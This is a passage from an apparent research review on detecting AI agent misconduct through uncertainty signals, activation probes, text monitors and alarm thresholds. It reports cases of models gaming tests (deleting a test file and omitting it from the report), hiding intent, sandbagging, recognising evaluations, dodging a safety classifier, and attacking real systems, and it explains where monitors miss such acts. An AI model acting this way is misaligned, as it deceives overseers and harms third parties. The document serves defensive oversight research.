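In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler approach that needs no access to a model's internals. They told 12 models to quit a task if they lacked information or could not rule out harmful consequences. The models then worked through 144 simulated scenarios in which a user's request was harmless but left out something important. In one, a user wants to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the model lacks the information to be sure it has the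 right person.

The instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. The results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. GPT-4o became safer but lost 0.31 points of helpfulness.

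These results support giving agents a way to stop, but they provide less evidence about uncertainty as a signal. The instruction mentioned possible harm as well as missing information, so either could have caused the improvement. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the scores. Because every scenario deliberately left something out, the study also does not show how often the agents would quit ordinary work unnecessarily.

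### Early warning in a robot-control model

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, June 2026) compared an internal failure signal with a measure of disagreement in a robot's actions. The study used OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Mahato and Ren ran it in a simulator on five tasks, 20 times each, then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the image. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

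One monitor is a linear probe trained on one activation per step to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. For comparison, another monitor measures how much the model's chosen actions differ across several slightly shifted copies of each image. The table gives the AUROC of each monitor on steps from failed runs.

| Monitor | Disturbance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 16 | Covered image, as in training | 0.972 |
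| Action disagreement | Covered image | 0.496 |
| Same probe, without retraining | Shifting camera | 0.689 |

The action-disagreement score predicted failures no better than guessing. The model's chosen movements were about as consistent just before a failure as at other times, so a monitor triggered by inconsistent behaviour would have missed the problem. The activations did contain a usable pattern, at least for the disturbance Mahato and Ren used to train the probe.

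However, the AUROC of 0.972 makes performance look better than it is. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.352. Steps just before a failure are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings, as they did in the earlier example of 10,000 agent tasks.

Mahato and Ren also trained and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe may have learned to recognise particular scenes, or how far a task had progressed, so its score on new scenes could be much lower. Mahato and Ren say the result shows that the steps can be separated after the fact, and they do not claim to have predicted failures in independent runs. They also did not test whether a monitor that uses only the camera images would do as well.

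After the threshold was set using runs with undisturbed images, the probe still produced an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of the 100 undisturbed runs. But if every warning called a person, 100 runs would produce about 332 calls. That number might be acceptable if each warning made the robot pause and take another picture instead.

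Responding to a warning can also change the signal. When the system replaced the robot's action with a do-nothing command during warnings, the probe's AUROC on the covered images fell to 0.815. Piatrashyn and colleagues note a similar effect in their household tests, where handing a step to the larger model changes the situations the small model faces next. Developers need to test a threshold while the system is responding to warnings.

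### Confident errors

The best-known objection to an uncertainty trigger is that models are often wrong without being uncertain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied cases in which a model gives a false answer although it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Between 10% and 40% of these errors scored above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and many correct answers scored below it. A trigger at that threshold would miss a substantial share of these errors and also stop the model on many questions it would have answered correctly.

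How many false answers count as certain depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. *HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy at two temperatures, and even more of the false answers counted as certain at the lower one. This is expected, since a lower temperature makes the samples more alike whether or not they are right.

Rephrasing the question exposes some confident errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur under every wording tested. It calls the recurring errors "confabulations", which nearly reverses the meaning Farquhar and colleagues gave the word. If the coding agent names package B ten times and then package A when the question is reworded, a monitor that samples both wordings will detect the disagreement, but it will miss errors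 that recur under every wording.

Internal measurements may detect more. The network's scores for the possible next tokens contain information that their probabilities do not. Scores of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as scores of 3 and −5, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) uses the scores directly and reports better detection of false answers in cases where semantic entropy fails. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites evidence that activations can indicate that a question has no answer even when the model invents one.

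These methods let fewer confident errors go unnoticed, but they will probably not catch all of them. If a model learned a common misconception from its training data, its activations may look much the same as they do for a fact. A lack of alerts from an uncertainty monitor is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

### Hard but harmless tasks

Uncertainty often reflects a task's difficulty, and a difficult task is not necessarily a harmful one. In the desktop study, the weaker model's warnings about the stronger model's work were concentrated on 31 tasks. Claude Opus 5 working alone completed 52% of those tasks, compared with 75% of the other tasks that the weaker agent had handed over, so the warnings did identify hard tasks. However, the benchmark contains ordinary computer work, and the study did not measure whether any action was dangerous.

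The system handed over between 43% and 64% of all tasks, depending on the weaker agent, and the researchers had aimed for these rates. This is a reasonable way to divide work between two models, but if every handover opened an incident, about half of all normal work would be under investigation.

An agent can also be uncertain when several choices are equally good. If it could reasonably open either of two files first, its next-token probabilities may be evenly split even though neither choice is risky.

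The best way to avoid many pointless interruptions is to combine uncertainty with how much harm a mistake would do, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do in their rule. A developer could ignore uncertainty while an agent reads files and apply a strict threshold before it sends money or deletes data. But the developer would then have to list the dangerous actions, so the trigger would lose part of its advantage over monitors that detect only problems specified in advance.

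### Confidence shifted by training

Uncertainty thresholds, like probe thresholds, may not carry over from one model to another. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. They estimated each model's confidence from how often it chose to act. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

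The models also differed in how confident they had to be before acting. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right exceeded about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano usually passed decisions on until that chance reached 91%. Neither size nor architecture predicted these differences. A model's confidence can also be accurate on average but wrong in particular conditions. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

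An overconfident model in effect applies a lower threshold than its developers intended. If the threshold is 75% and the model overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, it will act whenever its true chance is above 65%.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice between acting and handing over in 62% of cases. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the cost calculation, it did so in essentially all cases, including on a type of decision it had not seen in training. However, each question stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that statement, the model invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to use a given probability correctly, but not to estimate its own reliably.

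This study measured decisions, which are outputs, so it does not show how far training shifts token entropy or error probes. The obvious precaution for all these signals is to set the threshold again for each new version of a model. Wang and colleagues avoid relying on stated probabilities by ranking the scores and handing over a fixed share of tasks. That keeps the number of handovers predictable, but if a new version makes twice as many mistakes, more of them will get through.

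### Deliberate misconduct

The most serious limitation for incident detection is that a model can break a rule without being uncertain about what to do. If the coding agent has found an open route out of its sandbox and settled on using it, ten samples of its next step may all contain the same download command, so the semantic entropy is zero. A model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous capabilities could also give the same wrong answer every time.

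Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not address models that systematically mislead users, or whose training has systematically produced dangerous behaviour, and that these problems need separate methods.

Some misconduct involves uncertainty. For example, an agent looking for a way around a restriction may not know which attempt will succeed. But an agent fixing an ordinary bug often doesn't know which fix will work either, and its uncertainty would look the same.

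Developers can also ask a model about its conduct and use the same probabilities to assess its answer, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when they compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. But this is a test for deception that depends on asking the right question, so it does not support the idea that general uncertainty will reveal misconduct.

### Deferral, review or incident

The evidence supports using uncertainty to trigger deferral. Even weak signals improved the division of work between two models, and a false alarm led to little more than an unnecessary question or extra computation. Developers should still compare these systems with random deferral, since handing cases to a better model or a person often improves the results no matter how the software chooses them.

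Human review is justified when an uncertain action would be hard or impossible to reverse. The agent should wait for the review before acting, because the main benefit of an early signal is the chance to prevent harm, such as the deletion of a database. A sudden rise in deferrals across many tasks, for example after a new model version or a change to a tool, could also justify a review of the system, although none of these studies tested that use.

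High uncertainty alone does not justify opening an incident. It is not evidence that anyone suffered harm or that a safeguard failed, and it usually means only that the task is difficult. An incident would exist if the agent was required to stop above a certain level of uncertainty but continued, because it would have bypassed a control. The evidence would be the logged action and the rule it broke, and the uncertainty score would help explain why the rule applied.

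## When internal and external indicators disagree

An internal signal can trigger an alarm while the outputs look normal, or fail to trigger one when the outputs show harm. The table gives the likely explanations for each combination.

| | Outputs look normal | Outputs raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal alarm** | A hazard not yet acted on, concealed misconduct, a model that is only discussing or refusing the topic, or a faulty probe | Probably a real problem, unless both monitors reacted to the same harmless text |
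| **Internal signal quiet** | Normal operation, or a problem that both monitors missed | A sincere error, a mistaken picture of the situation, or a harm for which no probe exists |

Some disagreements come only from the choice of threshold. The AgentDecept probe that Zhang and colleagues trained caught 19% of the trajectories with false claims at its strictest threshold, which allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. It caught 56.8% when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2%. The agents' behaviour was the same in both cases, but 38% of the trajectories with false claims moved from the bottom row of the table to the top.

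### What an internal alarm can mean

Suppose a probe for security violations gives a high score while the coding agent's text and tool calls look normal. The agent may have found a way out of its sandbox but not used it yet, which is a hazard. It may have escaped and hidden the evidence. It may only be reading a warning about sandbox escapes or refusing to attempt one. Or the probe may have responded to something irrelevant.

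Anthropic had to separate these possibilities when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose system card it published in April 2026. It used sparse autoencoder features, which are learned components of a model's activations, and chose ones that corresponded to deception, reward hacking, distress and other listed concepts. Software flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based program then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

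For individual cases, Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training a verbalizer together with a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but the training does not directly reward accuracy. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, and gives more weight to a theme that recurs across many tokens.

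### Strain as an early warning

The clearest proposal for using internal signals to detect a hazard comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. This produces a vector for each emotion, and a monitor can score any new activation by how strongly it points in that vector's direction. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

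One set of coding tasks had impossible requirements. In one task, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit, and the "desperate" score rose after each failed attempt. The score spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the tests passed.

The researchers then added the "desperate" vector to the model's activations, a technique called steering, and the model cheated more often. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A monitor checking that text for signs of strain would have found none, though the shortcut was still visible in the code.

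*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, proposes using these readings as early warnings. A spike in the readings for desperation or panic during training or deployment could trigger closer scrutiny of the model's outputs. Anthropic argues that this general signal might work better than a list of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations. It presents this as a potential application, not as a monitor with a measured false positive rate.

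False alarms would probably be common, because the vectors respond to any character's emotions, including those of the user or a fictional person. In a scenario where the model works as an email assistant, the "desperate" score first rose when the model read an executive's pleading emails, and rose again when it decided to blackmail him. Most of the strongest readings that Sofroniew and colleagues examined in training transcripts came from emotional text that the task required or that the model was reading. The "panicked" vector also responded to a broken user interface and to a document that gave the wrong number of customers.

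A monitor for desperation could miss some kinds of misconduct. Anthropic found that early versions of Mythos Preview scored higher on positive emotions and lower on negative ones just before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more frequent, and steering it towards frustration made them rarer. But in other tests of Mythos Preview, desperation rose over repeated failures and fell when the model cheated, as it had in Sonnet 4.5. Developers would need to know which behaviour they want to predict before deciding whether to treat a high or a low reading as a warning.

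### Concealment without a trace in the text

Anthropic documents several cases in which internal readings suggested concealment or rule-breaking that Mythos Preview did not mention in its text. In one, the task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The verbalizer described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but the model wrote nothing about checks or graders. Anyone who read the script could have found the macros, but the activations added evidence about why the misleading line was there.

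In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing in writing that "removing a file is different". It later reported that all five tests passed but didn't mention the deletion. The model never mentioned grading, but grading appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking a rule but none for awareness of a grader.

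Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer here because the same theme appeared at so many tokens, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the missing feature. That is plausible, but the prompt stated that most of the reward depended on the failing tests, so the verbalizer may partly have picked up the subject of grading from the prompt. Anthropic also did not test whether awareness of a grader influenced the model's behavior.

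Even when internal features correctly indicate secrecy, they may not show that the model intends to deceive. In a third case, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check but did not show that the model considered it wrong. The classifier also blocked the workaround, and the model then wrote a clean script.

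### Awareness of being tested

An internal signal can also cast doubt on harmless outputs. If it suggests that the model recognised a test, the model may have behaved better than it would in real use.

In its automated safety audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. It found clear signs in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In most of the clear cases, the model did not mention a test. For example, when a simulated user pressed it to help buy weapons-grade uranium, it refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's internal activations included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

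In ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, by contrast, only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed signs of awareness of being tested, which suggests that the verbalizer does not describe everything as a test. Anthropic notes that false readings could be more common in higher-stakes conversations, which resemble its audits more closely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the same kind of unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and support their findings with independent methods.

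Anthropic tested whether awareness affected behaviour by weakening the related representations in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeating the audits. The model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, and its scores for following harmful system prompts and for deception rose slightly. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The original audits therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, although even with steering it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

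### Discussion, refusal and faulty probes

A refusal can set off an internal alarm, as the design of misuse probes suggests. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "angry" vector became active when Claude refused to help design features that exploit children. An operator who treated every spike in this vector as a sign of misconduct would also investigate the model for correctly refusing harmful requests.

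Fiction causes similar problems for deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a general probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also scored a truthful answer as deceptive in a scenario about Boeing. The paper suggests that such a probe may score true statements as deceptive when the model is playing a role that calls for lying, such as a company spokesperson. A more specific probe, based on prompts that ask for overt lies, scored the same answer as honest.

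*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows that harmless habits can easily mislead a probe. A red team trained models for a blue team to investigate, including some that sandbagged unless they received a password. Deception probes worked well on one of these models, Cedar. Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, and higher than those of the model it was made from.

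The red team had also given two other models, Baobab and Oak, habits that it expected to cause false alarms: overusing double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. Both models set off the probes, and the false alarms were difficult to correct. Other errors had no obvious explanation. In tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to give Cedar higher deception scores when it played correctly than when it lost on purpose. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

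### Harm without an internal alarm

One transcript from Mythos Preview contains both kinds of disagreement. Anthropic reports that the model had been told not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. An access log would have shown a breach despite the absence of an internal warning signal.

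The situation reversed once the model had seen the answer. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, and the model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. A monitor that read only the submission would have found a plausible estimate. But the model had written in its chain of thought that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so a monitor that read the chain of thought could have caught the concealment without reading any activations.

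An uncertainty monitor misses sincere mistakes that a model makes confidently, and a deception probe can miss harmful behaviour that a model rationalises. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. One lies, and the other, the "fanatic", writes a rationalisation for its hostile behaviour. A probe that read the last token of the prompt detected the liar 96% of the time in one comparison, but overall it could not distinguish the fanatic from the original model.

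Another probe measured the activation between the model's reasoning and its answer, on a scale where known deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1. The fanatic model scored 10.05 after its own rationalisation. That score is so far outside the range of the examples that it is weak evidence of how honest the model was, but it confirms that the probe detected no deception. The probe failed because it tested for lying and the model wasn't lying, so a probe for hostility might have reacted.

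Developers also cannot train a probe for every harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Diario TI (2026), citing The Hacker News, reports that one of them was a false report to the Philadelphia police, which Claude sent on 18 July and Anthropic discovered on 28 September. Agents submit forms as part of their ordinary work, so a probe that recognised form submission would need to distinguish a false police report from thousands of legitimate submissions.

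### Anthropic's July 2026 incidents

A model can also cause harm because it is mistaken about its situation. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

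The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into another machine and find secret information. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the evaluation, had left them with internet access. The prompts also set no limits on where to look. According to Anthropic, all three models initially took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise, but their reactions differed when evidence suggested otherwise.

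Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company, and across these runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

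Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and the systems showed the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its network. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model assumed they were scripted participants in the exercise.

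After failing to reach its assigned target, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. For most of the run, it assumed the systems were simulated. Later it noticed that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

A false belief therefore explains how all three incidents began, but does not fully explain what Opus 4.7 did after recognising a real system. Anthropic says that in those runs the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine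 Safety Research* reports that, according to a company filing in October, four models gained unauthorised access and Anthropic found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight.

Anthropic bases its July account of the models' beliefs on their prompts, actions and written reasoning. It reports no activation readings, so the incidents do not show that internal signals were absent. A probe for cyberattacks would probably have raised an alarm, but it would have done the same in runs where a model attacked only simulated targets, as instructed. The incidents differed from those runs in that the targets were real, and activations could reflect this only if the model had recognized it from the text it received.

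The reasoning that misleads a model can also mislead a text monitor that reads it. Diario TI reports a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, about an incident with Mythos 5. A monitor flagged far fewer actions when it could read the model's reasoning than when it could not, probably because the reasoning made the actions seem justified. Hiding the reasoning from one of two text monitors would be a cheap way to detect this problem.

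### When the external record is wrong

Outputs may seem normal only because nobody has examined them. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of the traffic that included the evaluations. If each of the six runs had that chance of being reviewed, the chance that anyone would have read at least one was about 1.2%. Every monitor missed the incidents until the retrospective search, although the transcripts contained clear evidence of them.

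Transcripts can be false. In one 2026 incident, they did not match what the agents had done. If an internal alarm conflicts with a harmless-looking transcript, investigators should not assume that the transcript is correct.

### Telling the explanations apart

To help explain a disagreement, investigators can examine system logs, rerun the case, apply a second probe or change the activations. The table gives the results they would typically expect from three of these checks.

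| Explanation | System logs | Rerunning the case | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard not yet acted on | No violation | The harmful action appears in some reruns | Also raises an alarm |
| Concealed misconduct | A violation that the model did not report | Concealment depends on incentives or oversight | Also raises an alarm |
| Discussion or refusal | No violation | The model keeps refusing or only discusses the topic | Quiet, if its training included such cases |
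| Faulty probe | No violation | The alarm follows an irrelevant detail, such as wording | Quiet |
| Sincere error or mistaken picture | A real but unintended effect | Behaviour changes when the prompt gives the correct facts | Often quiet |

Investigators should check logs first because logs can show whether harm is still happening. In Anthropic's incidents, they would have shown whether the machines were connected to the internet, which was the most important question. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

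Investigators can rerun a session repeatedly to measure how likely the harmful action was. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut recorded coding sessions off just before a destructive action and had the model continue from that point repeatedly. Investigators can also change one detail at a time. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this to create lies that a text monitor could not identify. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that favoured a different answer. They ran each hinted question up to 16 times to collect both honest and false answers to it, so a difference in probe scores between those answers cannot come from the subject of the question. Reruns are less informative if the model recognises them as tests.

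A second probe is useful only if it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic built a separate probe for test awareness from pairs of prompts, but the probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. Anthropic was more confident in transcripts that both methods clearly flagged. Investigators may learn more about the limits of their tools than about the model when two methods disagree, as they did about the deleted test file.

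Steering tests whether an internal signal affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. The software replaces each activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

where *v* is the vector for the concept and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* weakens the concept. In its experiments on test awareness, Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 relative to the average size of an activation, because stronger changes began to produce garbled outputs. It also steered with unrelated vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, to check that the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general.

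Internal signals can be hard to interpret even when they clearly influence behaviour. In one session, Mythos Preview searched another program's memory for credentials it did not have. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model refused more often. Weakening the feature also reduced it, because the model no longer considered the risky method and used ordinary ones instead. A high reading on this feature could therefore have come before either a violation or a refusal.

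All of these checks depend on access to the model and its records. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. Investigators who cannot query a model cannot rerun the case or steer the model's activations, so a developer that wants independent answers has to keep the model, the logs and the original settings available to them.

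## Thresholds, base rates and false alarms

Every alert takes time to investigate, and the threshold determines how many alerts there are. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms. This trade-off applies to both activation and text monitors, and it is hardest to manage when bad cases are rare.

### Base rates

Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 agent tasks, 100 of which are bad, and scores them all with a monitor that has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 90 of the bad tasks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. The earlier example of 10,000 tasks had the same false positive rate but a precision of 45%, because one task in 100 was bad rather than one in 10,000.

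The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds that an alert is true = (bad tasks / harmless tasks) × (recall / false positive rate)

In this example, the odds that an alert is true are (100/999,900) × (0.90/0.01), or about 1 to 111. Raising recall to 100% would barely change them, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would improve them tenfold. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless tasks.

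Computer security has had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with formalising it as the base-rate fallacy. The survey also cites measurements from one large organisation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

The usual remedy is to have a person or a language model review the alerts. If the reviewer keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, 81 true and about 100 false alerts remain. The operator misses nine more bad tasks, but the number of alerts to investigate falls from 10,089 to about 181, of which 45% are true.

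### When both stages make the same mistakes

This result assumes that the monitor and the reviewer make independent errors, so that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong about a harmless task the monitor flagged than about any other harmless task. That is optimistic, because the 9,999 harmless tasks the monitor flagged are the ones that look most like bad ones. An authorised security exercise, for example, may set off a probe and also alarm a reviewer who reads the transcript. The table shows what happens if the reviewer still keeps 90% of the true alerts but finds the false ones harder to reject.

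| False alerts the reviewer keeps | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Research on face recognition provides some evidence that errors overlap in this way. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people catch false matches made by commercial software. The software made fewer errors at stricter thresholds, but the remaining ones were harder to spot. At the strictest threshold, the share of false matches that reviewers caught fell by more than half. The study did not involve language models, but any strict filter may leave its reviewer with the hardest cases. Developers should therefore measure a reviewer's error rate on the monitor's own alerts, since a rate measured on ordinary traffic may be far too low.

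A reviewer also can't recover the ten bad tasks that the monitor missed. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI designed its activation probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that causes some false alarms, and selects a random 5% of unflagged activity for further review. In this example, a 5% sample would contain about 49,500 unflagged tasks, including an average of 0.5 missed bad tasks.

### Alarms over a long task

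A monitor that checks an agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a harmless task has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1% over ten steps and 64.2% over 20. To keep that chance at 1% for a ten-step task, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

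Steps in the same task are rarely independent, because each one adds to a transcript that the agent keeps reading. Gao shows that without assuming independence, a 5% alarm rate per step could mean that anywhere from 5% to 50% of ten-step tasks raise an alarm. The figure is 5% if the same tasks raise an alarm at every step, and 50% if no task raises more than one. Developers have to count how many whole tasks raise an alarm, because more test data on single steps would not narrow this range.

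Repeated checks also improve recall. If a bad task contains four bad steps and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it catches at least one 94% of the time. But the alarm may come too late if the first bad step does the damage.

False alarms also accumulate when a developer runs several monitors at once. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tracks five internal measurements for signs that a model is deteriorating and checks each for both rises and falls, which makes ten tests. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm over a fixed period could allow each test 0.5%, which works even if the tests are related. But the operator has to know each test's true false-alarm rate, and the paper had too little data to establish these rates. In a simulation with 12 independent measurements, thresholds that had produced no false alarms on two calibration runs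 produced them on 4% to 58% of new runs, depending on the measurement. At least one of the 12 raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time. The 98.5% figure is extreme because there were only two calibration runs, but a developer with dozens of probes or text classifiers faces the same problem.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Gao's study compared text, activation and joint monitors on four tasks and tested whether any would work as an alarm. It distinguishes three levels of claim. *Representation accessibility* means that a probe can rank new cases by how likely they are to be bad. *Restricted predictive value* means that activations also improve on a capable monitor that sees the same text at the same moment. *Alarm-policy validity* requires a threshold, fixed in advance, that stays within its false-alarm limit on new cases and catches enough of the bad ones.

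For each claim, Gao requires developers to state what the monitor predicts, what text is available to a rival monitor, which cases count as the same, when the monitor takes its reading, what counts as one alarm, which rival monitor it must outperform, how they set the threshold, and the consequences of errors and the resources monitoring uses. Changing any of these changes the claim. For instance, a false positive rate per step doesn't support a claim about whole tasks.

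To set a threshold, Gao scores harmless cases that the monitor has not trained on and uses one of the highest scores, chosen so that the false alarm rate on new cases stays within the budget with 95% confidence. If the threshold is the highest of *m* harmless scores and the budget is *α*, the threshold is too low when none of the *m* cases came from the highest-scoring share *α* of all harmless cases. The probability of this is (1 − *α*)ᵐ, which must be no more than 0.05. A 5% budget therefore requires at least 59 cases, a 10% budget 29, and a 1% budget 299. A monitor that flags only one in 11,000 harmless tasks, as the base-rate example required, would need about 33,000. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case.

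The table gives the results for the monitors that combine text and activations. Each cell under a budget shows the false alarm rate on the test cases, followed by recall.

| What the monitor predicts | Harmless cases for setting the threshold | 5% budget | 10% budget | Highest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% | Restricted predictive value |
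| Refusal | 372 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% | Restricted predictive value |
| Agent follows a hidden instruction | 100 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% | Representation accessibility |
| Browser agent fails its task | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | Representation accessibility |

The browser agent had too few harmless cases for either budget, so its monitor never raised an alarm. Gao does not report this as a false alarm rate of zero.

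The test with hidden instructions is the clearest example of how a probe can have a good AUROC and still miss most bad cases. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B tried each case ten times after reading a tool result that contained an attacker's instruction. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, it detected none at the threshold for a 5% budget and four at the 10% threshold. This can happen because a few harmless cases with very high scores barely affect the AUROC but can raise the threshold above the scores of almost all the bad cases. Gao had planned this probe as a secondary analysis. The main probe, which read only the last token, had a lower AUROC but detected two of the 38 at the 5% threshold.

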